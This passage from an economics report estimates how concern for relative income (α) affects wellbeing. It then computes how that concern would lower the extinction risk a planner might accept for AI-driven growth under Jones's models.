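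But this conclusion requires reported wellbeing to be proportional to utility, and it may not be. If the true γ is 2 but people rate their lives by percentage differences in income, their ratings would rise by the same amount with every doubling of income, even though each doubling added half as much utility as the one before. Kahneman and Deaton consider proportional judgement a basic fact of perception, known as Weber's law, which also applies to loudness and brightness. The straight line could therefore partly reflect how people make judgements.

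Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge a related problem, which is that their index assumes the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Other ways of scoring the answers rank countries almost identically, but none can show that the steps are equal in utility. Killingsworth's question about how people feel at the moment they are asked may be less affected by Weber's law, because they don't have to assess their circumstances to answer it, though they still have to place the feeling on a scale.

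The range of incomes is also too narrow. Killingsworth's top group earned about seven times the median household. A 55-fold rise, as in Jones's model with logarithmic utility, would take the median household to $4.7 million a year, and Killingsworth's data cover only half of the doublings in that rise. Suppose utility is logarithmic up to seven times today's income and has a γ of 2 beyond that. Killingsworth's surveys would show the same straight line, but in Jones's calibration, where today's utility is 6, utility could never rise above 9.

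Some of the Forbes group may have lived on incomes of that size. But 49 people are too few to establish the shape of the curve relating wellbeing to income, and they were also richer than almost everyone they knew.

### Higher incomes or higher standing

All of these comparisons between individuals are limited as evidence about α for the same reason. Richer people can buy more than poorer people and also rank above them in income, and either could explain their higher wellbeing.

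People in one country at one time have roughly the same reference consumption, C. When γ = 1, comparison lowers everyone's utility by the same amount, α log C, so the line relating wellbeing to log income has the same slope whether α is 0 or 1. If α were 1, a household on $200,000 would still be happier than one on $50,000, but doubling everyone's income would make neither happier. These studies therefore provide evidence about γ but hardly any about α.

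Concern for standing can make the evidence on γ misleading. In form B, utility from absolute consumption can have a ceiling while utility from relative consumption keeps rising with log(c/C). With γ = 2 and α = 0.9, the slope of wellbeing against log income would be only about 12% lower for the typical household in Killingsworth's upper income group than in the lower one. That would be hard to distinguish from a straight line, yet growth that raised everyone's consumption would add very little to wellbeing, and the gains would soon run out. A straight line is therefore good evidence that γ is near 1 only if α is not close to 1.

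The data count against one simple version of the relative-income theory, in which people care only about their rank in the whole population. About 91% of Killingsworth's participants earned less than $200,000, so going from $200,000 to over $500,000 moves someone up the ranking by about 8 percentage points, compared with 25 for going from $45,000 to $85,000. If only national rank mattered, the larger raise would add about a third as much wellbeing as the smaller one. On the straight line it adds nearly twice as much. But this test doesn't rule out that people care about their rank within a smaller group, such as other surgeons or other rich families.

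Other results in the smartphone data don't settle the matter either. The link between income and feelings was steeper among people who saw money as a sign of success, as one would expect if standing matters. People's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the link. But people may feel in control because they can pay an unexpected bill, which general growth would make easier, or because they can outbid others for a house, which it would not.

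Killingsworth has also found that higher earners are happier outside work but not at work. He told Knowledge at Wharton that money can buy better holidays or someone to mow the lawn, but not a nicer boss. This fits the idea that what people buy matters more than their standing, since colleagues are an obvious group to compare oneself with. But he also thinks better-paid jobs have drawbacks that cancel out their benefits, and these drawbacks could hide the pleasure of earning more than colleagues.

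Killingsworth applies his results to national growth. Like Stevenson and Wolfers, he attributes the stagnation of American happiness to growth that went mostly to the rich. By their estimates, that explains only part of it, and people comparing their incomes with others' could account for the rest.

### Separating the two effects

To separate absolute from relative income, researchers need to vary how many people get richer as well as who does. They could give equal cash grants to a tenth of the households in some randomly chosen towns and to every household in others. Recipients' incomes would rise by the same amount in both, but only those in the first kind of town would move ahead of most of their neighbours. If recipients' wellbeing rose by 0.5 points in the first kind of town and 0.3 points in the second, α would be 0.4. Researchers would have to adjust for any rise in local prices,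 and the estimate would miss comparisons with people in other towns.

Most causal studies of cash gains lack the second group. Donnelly and colleagues describe two studies of lottery winners. In the first, from 1978, 22 people who won about $480,000 on average were no happier than non-winners. In the second, from 2007, 137 people who won about $200,000 on average had more mental stress that year but slightly better wellbeing two years later. The much larger Swedish study by Lindqvist and colleagues found a lasting rise in life satisfaction.

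Lottery studies can test γ if researchers check whether winners who were already rich gain as much from doubling their income as poorer winners do. These studies alone can't determine α, because winning raises a person's income relative to others as well as in absolute terms.

National growth is closer to giving everyone a raise. *Economic development and emotional well-being* follows 33 European countries over time and finds that when a country's GDP rises, its people tend to report better everyday feelings as well as higher life satisfaction. This is evidence against an α of 1 for feelings, though the researchers don't claim that growth caused the improvement. Estimating α would also require knowing how much better richer people in those countries feel than poorer ones, measured with the same questions.

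## What range of values the evidence supports

Estimates of α run from −0.6 to 3.5, but comparing them supports a much narrower range. Averaging them would make little sense, because they contain different errors and often measure different things.

The choice experiments are the easiest to compare because Wendner and Goulder (2008), in *Status Effects, Public Goods Provision, and the Excess Burden*, converted five of them to one scale. Their averages for α run from 0.20 to 0.65 when they assume that people's values follow a bell curve, and from 0.21 to 0.53 when they let the answers determine the distribution. The margin of error within each study is about 0.1 at most, so the differences between studies must come from the questions or the respondents rather than chance.

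| Design | Implied α | Uncertainty | Likely bias | Covers growth shared by everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness regressions with a reference group | Often about 1, but 0.4 to 3.5 | Very large, often compatible with both 0 and 1 | Mostly upward | Only within the chosen group |
| Neighbours' earnings (Luttmer) | 0.76 for couples, perhaps 0.57 for all adults | 0.36 to 1.8 for couples | Upward from local prices, downward from missing comparisons with people elsewhere | Only locally |
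| Neighbours' income (Gallup) | 0.33, or 0.16 with controls | About 0 to 0.5 with controls | Downward with controls | Only locally |
| Choice experiments | 0.20 to 0.65 | Small within studies, large between them | Either way | Yes, within one society |
| Norwegian tax records | At least 0.17 to 0.22 | No upper limit | Downward | Yes, within one country |
| Indian household spending | 0.25 | Depends on the model | Either way | Only among peers |
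| Rich and poor countries compared | −0.6 to 0.3 | About 0.2 to 0.5 either way | Downward | Yes, within one country |
| National growth over time, outside the United States (Stevenson and Wolfers) | −0.6 to 0.4 | About 0.4 to 0.8 either way | Downward from yearly swings in personal income, upward from rescaling | Yes, within one country |
| Long-run growth rates (Easterlin) | About 1 | Too imprecise to exclude 0.5 | Upward from rescaling | Yes, within one country |
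| American happiness since 1972 | About 1 | 0.25 to 1.8 | Upward | Yes, within one country |

The last column of the table matters most for AI-driven growth. Only choice experiments and national comparisons give a value of α for a whole society, and none of the designs measures what happens when the whole world gets richer at once.

### Why the designs disagree

The regressions give high values of α partly because their estimates of the benefit of own income, the denominator of α, are small. *Income*, a chapter of the textbook *Wellbeing* by Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve (2023), collects estimates of this benefit, measured as the rise in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the logarithm of income rises by 1 (income nearly triples). The last column below shows the α that each estimate would imply if the harm from comparison were always 0.10.

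| Source of the estimate | Benefit of own income | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery winners | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Layard and De Neve's benchmark | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Different people in Britain | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| The same people in Britain over time | 0.04 | 2.5 |

The same modest harm can therefore produce an α of 0.25 or 2.5. Layard and De Neve suggest ignoring the estimates that follow the same people over time, because errors in reported income distort changes more than levels and the effects of a raise may take time to appear. The lottery estimate avoids both reverse causation and errors in reported income, and it is the highest of the four, which is a good reason to discount values of α above 1.

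The low estimates from studies of neighbours have a different explanation. If a person's α is 0.5 but neighbours make up only a fifth of the people she compares herself with, an accurate study of neighbours would find 0.1. An equally accurate choice experiment that tells her the average income of the whole society could find the full 0.5.

The estimate of α also depends on the outcome measured. The Gallup interviews give a higher α for everyday happiness than for how people rate their lives, while choice experiments measure what people would prefer. Preferences match Jones's model most closely, but someone who cares only about how people feel has reason to use a higher value.

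This does not settle the dispute over national growth, because Easterlin and his critics are asking the same question. Layard and De Neve report a test of Easterlin's objection that his critics confuse booms with long-run growth, using data from 14 European countries since the 1970s. After adjusting for unemployment and inflation, they find a gradient of 0.29 for national income, and separating the long-run trend from the business cycle makes no difference. With a benchmark of 0.30 for individuals, α would be 0.03.

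But the same equation gives a gradient of −0.11 with the World Values Survey, which puts α at about 1.4. The standard errors are 0.17 for the European gradient and 0.20 for this one, so the two don't differ significantly. If we treat them as independent and give more weight to the more precise one, the gradient is about 0.12 and α is about 0.6, with a range from −0.3 to 1.4. Adding a separate adjustment for each year lowers the European gradient from 0.29 to 0.08 and raises α to 0.73. Economists can therefore reach either side's conclusion by choosing a survey or a set of controls, and the data are too weak to resolve the disagreement.

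Comparisons between rich and poor countries are more precise, but they can mislead. Layard and De Neve find a gradient of 0.33 between countries after adjusting for things like trust and freedom, close to the 0.30 among individuals. This looks like strong evidence for an α of 0. They point out in a footnote that it isn't proof, because wellbeing could depend on

b log(own income / national average) + b log(national average / world average).

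The national average cancels out, leaving b log(own income / world average). The gradients within and between countries would then be identical, even though α for worldwide growth would be 1.

### Values economists have used for policy

Economists who needed a single number have mostly taken it from one kind of evidence. Frank and Sunstein took one third from a Dutch survey, and Clark, Frijters and Shields took two thirds from data on Chinese villages.

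Wendner and Goulder chose 0.2 to 0.4 for a study of American taxes because they judged this range consistent with the choice experiments. The five studies average 0.38 with the bell curve and 0.37 without it, which supports the upper half of their range better than the lower half. The two lowest estimates, 0.20 and 0.28, come from studies that used a single value of α as the threshold, so Wendner and Goulder had to assume how widely people's values are spread around it. Under another plausible assumption, the two estimates fall to 0.15 and 0.26. The Costa Rican and Swedish studies, which used several thresholds, gave 0.43 and 0.65.

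In their model, someone who spends more makes everyone else relatively poorer, and the tax rate that corrects for this equals α. With a tax rate of 40% and workers who respond moderately to taxes, raising an extra dollar of revenue costs taxpayers 14 cents on top of the dollar itself if α is 0, 8 cents if α is 0.2, and nothing extra if α is 0.4. Kanbur and Tuomala (2013), in *Relativity, Inequality, and Optimal Nonlinear Income Taxation*, also conclude that concern for relative consumption justifies higher marginal tax rates.

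Johansson-Stenman and Sterner calculated discount rates for climate policy for every α from 0 to 1 instead of choosing one value. They put α at around 0.5 based on choice experiments and close to 1 based on studies such as Luttmer's, and noted that most estimates are well above zero. The economist Martin Weitzman had discussed a discount rate of 6%. With an α of 0.5, this falls to 5% if people care about the ratio of their consumption to others', and to 4% if they care about the difference. Nicholas Stern's rate of 1.4% stays the same in the ratio case and falls to about 0.75% in the difference case. The discount rate can therefore depend as much on how people compare themselves with others as on how strongly they do so.

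Their approach is more honest for growth that carries a risk of extinction, because no single study is reliable enough to settle the value of α. But some values are much better supported than others.

### A low, a middle and a high case

The low case is an α of 0.2. It requires that local prices explain most of the effect of rich neighbours, that people exaggerate their concern for position when they answer hypothetical questions, and that the gradient between rich and poor countries reflect income itself more than good institutions. This view is coherent and fits several results, including the Gallup estimate with controls and the Indian spending data. A much lower α is harder to defend, because the Norwegian tax records alone imply a minimum of about 0.2. One could still argue that Norway was unusual, since few countries let people look up their neighbours' incomes.

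The middle case is 0.4, close to the average of the choice experiments. This value assumes that the experiments' main errors roughly cancel, since estimates of α are too high if respondents face only imaginary stakes and too low if they hide their envy. Other designs come close to 0.4 after reasonable corrections. Allowing for prices or single people lowers Luttmer's estimate to between 0.34 and 0.57, and allowing for temporary income raises the estimates for Europe and Japan to between 0.4 and 0.7. This agreement is encouraging, but the corrections are uncertain.

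The high case is 0.7. It would be right if people compare themselves with many groups at once, so that studies of any one group miss most of the effect. Comparison would also have to explain most of why reported happiness in the United States has stayed flat, with rescaling and the decline of social ties playing smaller parts.

An α of 0.7 could also be right for the future even if 0.4 is right today. In form C of the utility function, with η = ½, the share of the benefit that disappears rises from 40% to 70% once consumption has grown 3.5-fold. Mageli's experiment gives some evidence that people care more about position as they get richer, but Wendner and Goulder's figures for the Swedish students suggest the opposite. α was 0.37 for students who saw low incomes in the questions and 0.22 for those who saw high ones, with 90 students in each group.

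The middle case deserves the most weight, because choice experiments estimate almost exactly the quantity that the growth models use, and their likely errors could bias the estimate up or down. The high case is less likely but has larger consequences. Under the formula 6/(1−α), a planner values a year of life at 7.5 years of consumption in the low case, 10 in the middle case and 20 in the high case.

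A reader who relies only on Stevenson and Wolfers' national gradients can defend an α near 0. They could accept that low-paid Californians disliked learning what their colleagues earned, but argue that such effects are too small to show up in national averages or that pleasure in other people's success offsets them. But most of Stevenson and Wolfers' own estimates over time have margins of error wide enough to include 0.4, which weakens this defence.

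Someone who relies on Easterlin's long-run comparisons can defend an α of 1. They could dismiss the choice experiments because people often misjudge what will make them happy. But they would need to explain why satisfaction rises with income in the European surveys, and why zero is a better reading of the data than a small positive effect.

No randomised study estimates α directly. The closest substitute combines the private benefit from the Swedish lottery, 0.38, with the benefit of national growth from the European surveys, 0.29. This gives an α of 0.24, or 0.79 with the yearly adjustment. Most of the uncertainty is in the effect of national growth, which nobody can randomise.

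Readers who find the arguments for 0 or 1 convincing should use that value. Either is possible, but only if most of the other evidence is wrong in the same direction.

### Should losses from envy count?

Even a perfect estimate of α would leave open the ethical question of whether a planner should count unhappiness caused by envy of others' gains as a reason to value growth less.

*A Welfarist Role for Nonwelfarist Rules* (Weinzierl 2016) gives an example in which a change would raise one person from $5,000 to $6,000 and another from $10,000 to $16,000. The poorer person is envious, so their wellbeing would fall from 120 to 110, while the richer person's would rise from 160 to 166. A planner who adds up wellbeing would reject the change, but one who ignored envy would accept it.

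The case for counting envy is that it makes people worse off. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that even if envy is a sin, moral thinking has to take its existence into account. The economist Marc Fleurbaey adds that people who resent a low position may feel that it undermines their dignity, which is not a petty complaint. A planner who leaves out feelings because they are unattractive is also no longer measuring wellbeing as people experience it.

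On the other side, John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others and should exclude antisocial preferences. Hayek thought a free society should give envy no official standing. Weinzierl argues, more practically, that policies that accommodate envy may damage trust over generations in ways no planner can calculate, and that a moral rule against envy may preserve what societies have learned about this damage. Even a planner who cares only about wellbeing might then do better by following the rule.

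Weinzierl also put his example to about 750 Americans online, split across seven versions of the survey. In the basic version, 54% preferred the richer, more unequal outcome, even though they could see that total wellbeing was lower. This rose to 63% when the survey explicitly described the poorer person as envious. But only 41% supported a policy that would move people from the first outcome to the second. Each version had only about 110 respondents, so these results show a divided public more than a clear majority.

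Some objections to counting envy apply mainly to redistribution. Robert Nozick argued that people would find something else to envy if incomes were more equal, and Elizabeth Anderson argued that acknowledging envy makes the envious feel worthless. These objections have less force against a planner who values AI-driven growth a little less because people compare incomes, since that planner isn't compensating anyone for their envy.

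What it means to ignore envy also depends on how we describe it. Layard and De Neve write the effect of income on wellbeing in two ways that are mathematically the same:

a₁ log Y − a₂ log Ȳ = (a₁ − a₂) log Y + a₂ log(Y/Ȳ).

Y is a person's own income, Ȳ is her reference income, and α is a₂/a₁. The left side describes people who enjoy their own income and suffer from other people's. If a planner refuses to count that suffering, only a₁ log Y remains, and growth that everyone shares is worth its full private benefit, as if α were 0. The right side describes people who enjoy being ahead. If a planner refuses to count that enjoyment, (a₁ − a₂) log Y remains, and shared growth is worth 1−α of the private benefit. It would be worth the same if the planner counted everything, because shared growth leaves Y/Ȳ unchanged.

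Research on taxes points to the same result. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares a government that respects people's concern for relative consumption with one that does not, and finds that both often arrive at very similar rules for marginal tax rates. The working-paper version links this similarity to cases where everyone cares equally about position and compares themselves with the average. Someone who considers status-seeking wasteful therefore has no reason to set α to 0.

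The objection to counting envy is stronger if comparison mostly makes people at the bottom unhappy without pleasing those at the top, as the Californian pay experiment and the German regressions suggest. But some of the harm would still not be envy, such as the harm to a family that loses a house to richer buyers or to a person whom others treat as inferior. If half of the comparison effect in the middle case is envy and the planner does not count it, α falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which is the low case.

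## How the range moves the acceptable extinction risk

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the one-time extinction risk worth accepting for 10% growth falls from 36% to 16% as α rises from 0 to 0.7. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk is about 5% at α = 0, and concern for relative income can lower it or slightly raise it, depending on how comparison enters the utility function.

Jones leaves out relative income, so every figure below with α above 0 is this report's own calculation from his equations and parameters. A year of life is worth six years of consumption, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and the weight on future years shrinks by 2% a year.

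### Running the AI for a number of years

In Jones's first model, a society runs the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. That ratio is 10 if the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk each year. For a planner who allows for comparison, a year of life is worth 6/(1−α) + log c when γ = 1. Setting this equal to 10 gives

log c = 10 − 6/(1−α).

With α at 0.2, the AI should run until log c reaches 2.5, which is a 12-fold rise in consumption. That takes 25 years and carries a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. With α at 0, the AI runs for 40 years and the risk is 33%. With α at 0.3, it runs for 14 years and the risk is 13%. At 0.4, a year of life is already worth ten years of consumption, so the planner never switches the AI on.

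The AI stays off whenever α is at least 1 − 6δ/g. This holds for every curvature and form of the utility function, because they all start from the same value of life today. But the threshold depends heavily on δ, the annual extinction risk, and Jones made up its value. If the risk is 0.5% a year, the threshold is 0.7. If it is 2% a year, the AI stays off even when α is 0.

The calculation also assumes that growth stops when the AI does. Suppose instead that the economy goes on growing at 2% a year, and that the risk arrives gradually while the AI runs. One more year of AI then adds only 8 percentage points of growth. Extinction would also destroy the ordinary growth still to come, which raises the value of a year of life by one more year of consumption. The AI should now stop when

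6/(1−α) + log c + 1 = 8.

With α at 0, AI-driven growth runs for 10 years and the total extinction risk is 9.5%. Any α above 0.14 rules it out, including the low case of 0.2.

### A single gamble with logarithmic utility

In Jones's second model, adopting the AI either kills everyone at once or speeds up growth forever. When γ = 1 and everyone's consumption grows at the same rate g, utility after t years is 6 + (1−α)gt. Added up over all future years, the constant 6 contributes 300 to welfare, and each percentage point of growth contributes 25(1−α). Welfare is therefore 300 + 50(1−α) with ordinary growth and 300 + 250(1−α) with AI. The cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of the two, which simplifies to

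δ* = 4(1−α) / (6 + 5(1−α)).

With α at 0.5, for example, welfare is 325 without AI and 425 with it, so the cutoff is 24%. The table includes the low, middle and high cases for α. The γ = 1 column starts at 36% instead of Jones's 35% because he used γ = 1.01.

| α | γ = 1, forms A and B | γ = 2, form B | γ = 2, form A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 (low case) | 32% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
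| 0.25 | 31% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.4 (middle case) | 27% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.7 (high case) | 16% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1−α gives a simpler version,

δ* = 4 / (V + 5),

where V is the value of a year of life to the planner, 6/(1−α). With logarithmic utility, α affects the cutoff only by raising V. Any doubt about V is therefore a doubt about the effect of α.

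Frank and Sunstein argue that a government that values a statistical life at $4 million should use $4.7 million to $7 million instead. The same proportional increase would raise V from 6 to between 7 and 10.5 and lower the cutoff to between 33% and 26%, which is close to the range between the low and middle cases. They also point out that if only relative income mattered, society could have more safety essentially for free. Here, that means growth would not justify any extinction risk when α is 1.

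V rises by less if workers compare themselves partly with colleagues who face the same dangers. With α at one third and colleagues making up half of the comparison group, the cutoff is 32% instead of 29%. If colleagues made up the whole group, V would stay at 6 and the cutoff at 36%, regardless of α.

The wage data of Kniesner and Viscusi point the other way. Their estimates would reduce the starting value of 6 to 4–4.5, which would raise the cutoff to 42–44% with α at 0 and 32–34% with α at 0.4. This correction is doubtful, but it is about as large as the effect of α in the middle case, and uncertainty about the value of life could easily hide that effect.

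### Why the form matters when γ is 2

Form B, which adds separate utilities from absolute and relative consumption, multiplies every gain from general growth by 1−α. With γ = 2, welfare is 300 + 25(1−α) with ordinary growth and 300 + 41.7(1−α) with AI. Because both totals are close to 300, the cutoff falls almost in proportion to 1−α. At α = 0.5 it is 2.6%, a little over half of Jones's 4.9%.

In form A, where people get utility from c/C^α, utility is 7 − 1/c^(1−α) when everyone's consumption grows together. The ceiling remains at 7, but people approach it more slowly. With α at 0, the yearly shortfalls from the ceiling add up to 25 with ordinary growth and 8.3 with AI, so AI adds 16.7 to welfare. With α at 0.5, the shortfalls are 33.3 and 14.3, and AI adds 19.0. Concern for relative income lowers welfare in both cases, but it does so more with ordinary growth, so the gain from AI is larger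 and the cutoff rises to 5.7%.

Once α is above about 0.6, the cutoff falls again, because even 10% growth brings people towards the ceiling only slowly.

In form A, the cutoff for infinite consumption rises with α. At γ = 2 it is 7.1% with α at 0, 11% with α at 0.7, and close to 14% when α is just below 1. People who cared about almost nothing except their standing would accept about twice as much risk for unlimited wealth as people who didn't care about standing at all. This happens because infinite consumption reaches the ceiling however little weight people put on absolute consumption. The result is hard to believe, and it suggests that form A is unreliable when α is high and incomes are very high. In form B, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls to 4.5% with α at 0.4 and 2.4% with α at 0.7.

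Form A is easier to justify at moderate values of α. Adopting AI is a risky choice on behalf of a whole generation, and Johansson-Stenman and Sterner found a lower curvature for such choices than for private gambles. But if the γ of 2 comes from the behaviour of whole economies, it already reflects that lower curvature, and form A gives the same cutoffs as form B.

The direction of the effect at γ = 2 therefore depends on where the estimate of γ came from. The effect is small either way, and the cutoff stays between 1.6% and 5.6% across the three cases.

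### Infinite consumption and form C

With γ = 1, utility in forms A and B has no ceiling as long as α is below 1. Infinite consumption is then worth any risk short of certain extinction, even for people who get 99% of the benefit of income from their relative position, because 1% of an infinite gain is still infinite.

Form C, the proposal by Turri, does change it. With α and η both at 0.5, utility can never rise above 6.69. If everyone reached that level at once, welfare would be 50 × 6.69, or 334.7. With ordinary growth, people approach the same ceiling over a century or two, and welfare is 315.3. The cutoff is

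1 − 315.3/334.7 = 5.8%.

So the acceptable risk falls from 100% to about 6%, with utility still logarithmic. Here are the results for the three cases, all with γ = 1 and η = 0.5:

| α | 10% growth, forms A and B | 10% growth, form C | Infinite consumption, forms A and B | Infinite consumption, form C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 9% | 100% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 5% | 100% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 2% | 100% | 3% |

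In the middle case, switching from form A or B to form C lowers the cutoff about as much as raising γ from 1 to 2 does in form A. Surveys of wellbeing at today's incomes could not easily detect the difference, since the two forms start out almost the same and diverge only as everyone gets much richer.

But the results depend on η, which nobody has estimated. With α at 0.4, raising η from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the cutoff from 8% to 54% for infinite consumption and from 5% to 21% for 10% growth. When η is close to 1, form C is hardly different from form A over the incomes that matter. The evidence that people care more about position as they get richer is mixed, so the 5% figure shows how far the cutoff could fall and is not a best guess.

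### Longer lives

If the AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, future utility loses weight at 1.5% a year instead of 2%. With γ = 1, welfare with AI becomes 400 + 444(1−α), while welfare without it is still 300 + 50(1−α). The cutoff is 59% with α at 0, about 50% with α at 0.4, and 41% with α at 0.7. With α at 1, growth is worthless, but the longer lives still justify a risk of

1 − 300/400 = 25%.

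With γ = 2, growth adds so little that α has almost no effect. In form B the cutoff is 29% with α at 0, 28% with α at 0.4 and 26% with α at 0.7.

Jones also describes a simpler world in which a fixed number of people are born each year, everyone lives equally long, and the planner doesn't discount the future. If AI doubles lifespans, a utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. In this example consumption doesn't change, so utility per year cancels out and the answer is the same for every α.

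The result is more extreme when the planner weights the future heavily. With a net discount rate of −0.45%, Jones finds a cutoff of about 91% at γ = 2 if AI brings infinite consumption and halves mortality. Setting α to 1 barely changes this, because nearly all of the gain comes from the lower death rate. The debate over relative income therefore matters mainly to people who expect AI to bring mostly wealth, or who think the medical gains would come without the dangerous systems.

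Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. His models also include improvements in quality of life. A high α would shrink the part that comes from higher incomes, but not the value of surviving.

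### When some people gain more than others

All of these calculations assume that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. Suppose a person's income grows by 2% a year with or without AI, while average income grows by 10% a year with AI. AI with no extinction risk then makes no difference to her if α is 0 and leaves her worse off if α is above 0.

With γ = 1, her utility changes each year by her own growth rate minus α times the average growth rate. If α is 0.4, her utility rises by 0.012 a year without AI and falls by 0.02 a year with it. Her total welfare is 330 without AI and 250 with it. She would be as well off with ordinary growth and a 24% risk of extinction as with an AI boom that carried no extinction risk but left her income behind the average.

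To be as well off as she would be without AI, she would need her income to grow by 2% + 8% × α a year, which is 3.6% in the low case, 5.2% in the middle case and 7.6% in the high case. A person's income could therefore grow much faster than incomes do today and still leave them worse off than they would be without AI.

This probably exaggerates the loss for someone far behind, because the formula assumes that she minds each doubling of the gap as much as the last. If people care more about their rank than about the size of the gap, as the Californian pay experiment suggests, most of the harm would come when others first overtake her.

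Unequal gains also change the planner's cutoff. Suppose everyone starts equal, AI raises growth to 10% for half of the population and leaves it at 2% for the other half, and people compare themselves with the average. With γ = 1, the cutoff is 22% if α is 0, 16% if α is 0.2, and 8.5% if α is 0.4. If α is 0.7, the planner rejects even a perfectly safe AI. Raising α from 0 to 0.4 reduces the acceptable risk by about a quarter when everyone gains equally, and by more than 60% when half the population gains nothing from AI.

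Taxes could share the gains more widely, which would move the planner's cutoff back towards the equal-growth figures. Jones infers that poor people have reason to accept more risk from AI because extra consumption is worth more to them, but this holds only if they get some of that consumption.

Existing inequality could also become more harmful. Suppose half the population consumes half the average and the other half consumes one and a half times the average. In form A with γ at 1, this inequality is as bad as everyone losing 13% of their consumption if α is 0, or 21% if α is 0.4. These percentages stay the same as the economy grows. Turri shows that in form C the loss grows with average consumption and eventually approaches 100%, even if inequality is small and never changes. Under form C, growth that keeps everyone's share of income constant would therefore bring less benefit than it would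 in an equal society.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose α is 0.4, half from comparisons with compatriots and half with people abroad, and AI raises growth to 10% in one country only. That country's planner would accept a 33% extinction risk, compared with 27% if growth rose everywhere. People elsewhere who compare themselves with that country would lose about 12% of their welfare even if the AI were safe, and they would share the extinction risk.

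Growiec and Prettner add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Relative income gives such people a further reason to go ahead. Someone with an α of 0.4 whose income grows by 15% a year while the average grows by 10% would accept a 43% risk, because AI would raise their relative income as well as their consumption.

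### Other versions of the model

Growiec and Prettner keep the basic gamble but set zero utility at bare subsistence, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1. With 10% growth and a 3% discount rate, they find that the highest acceptable extinction risk is 19.5%. Adding an α of 0.4 to their model lowers this to 13%, and an α of 0.7 lowers it to 7%. The proportional fall is slightly larger than in Jones's model because life is worth more relative to growth in theirs.

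At γ = 1.5 their cutoff for the same growth is 0.18%, and form B with an α of 0.4 would lower it to about 0.11%. Both are so small that the difference would hardly affect a decision about AI.

They also consider AI that brings 30% growth and then causes certain extinction at a known date. With γ = 1 and 3% discounting, their planner would accept this if extinction came at least 42 years after the AI takes over. The minimum wait rises to 51 years with an α of 0.4 and 65 years with an α of 0.7, because people need longer to enjoy the growth before it makes up for the lost future. At γ = 1.5, the planner requires 196 years even with α = 0.

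In another scenario, the yearly extinction risk rises with consumption until it reaches a maximum, then stays there. At γ = 1, with the same growth and discounting, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would accept a maximum of up to about 1.7% a year. A rough calculation that applies the full risk from the start suggests that an α of 0.4 would lower this limit by about a third. If the risk rises without limit as consumption grows, their planner rejects AI at γ = 1.5 for practically any rate of increase, so concern for relative income would not change the decision.

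Concern for relative income also raises the amount society should spend on safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, at γ = 1 and 30% growth, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With α at 0.4, the share rises to 94%, because the sacrifice hurts less if everyone gives up the same share and nobody falls behind. These figures assume that the economy keeps growing by 30% a year forever, so they are more useful for showing the direction of the effect than as spending targets.

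Jones notes that it may be best to delay the AI until it is safer. Concern for relative income strengthens this argument, because it makes a year of lost growth less harmful to wellbeing. Suppose adopting the AI now carries a 10% extinction risk. With γ = 1 and α at 0, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.55 percentage points. The required reduction falls to 0.35 points with α at 0.4 and to 0.13 points with α at 0.7. So even where α is too low to make society reject the AI, it may be high enough to justify waiting.

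The cutoff also depends on assumptions about population. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, argues that an AI capable of doubling lifespans would probably also affect birth rates, so the model should include faster population growth. With infinite consumption, Jones's original version gives a cutoff of 30%, which rises to 52% if population growth increases from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff is 36% if the planner values the logarithm of population instead of the number of people, and 8% with a more curved function.

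α makes little difference to the highest of these cutoffs, since the extra people don't become less valuable when everyone's income rises. In Jones's original version, with halved mortality and γ = 2, an α of 0.4 lowers the 30% only to 28% in form B.

The 36% figure is doubtful. harsimony sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, arguing that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing. The constant doesn't affect choices between two ways of living, but it matters here, as ū does, because extinction compares living with not existing. With 8 billion people the logarithm is about 23, and an extra percentage point of population growth adds only 0.01 to it each year, so most of the benefit from faster population growth would disappear.

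This probably also explains the 8% that harsimony obtains with today's actual population. That figure is close to the 7.1% that Jones finds for infinite consumption alone at γ = 2, where an α of 0.4 does lower the cutoff, to 4.5% in form B. Whether relative income matters therefore depends partly on how much a planner values adding people to an already large population.

### How α compares with the other assumptions

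The next table starts from the middle case with logarithmic utility, 10% growth and no change in mortality, where the cutoff is 27%. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | New cutoff |
|---|---|
| α of 0.2 or 0.7 instead of 0.4 | 32% or 16% |
| γ of 1.5 instead of 1 | 7% (form B) or 10% (form A) |
| γ of 2 instead of 1 | 3% (form B) or 6% (form A) |
| Growth with AI of 5% or 30% instead of 10% | 12% or 56% |
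| Mortality halved | about 50% |
| Weights on future years shrink by 1% or 4% a year instead of 2% | 40% or 16% |
| Form C with η = 0.5 | 5% |
| Half the population left at 2% growth | 8.5% |

Varying α across its whole plausible range moves the cutoff by 16 percentage points. That matters, but raising γ to 1.5 or the growth rate from 5% to 30% moves the cutoff more. Halving mortality raises the cutoff by more than setting α to 0 does.

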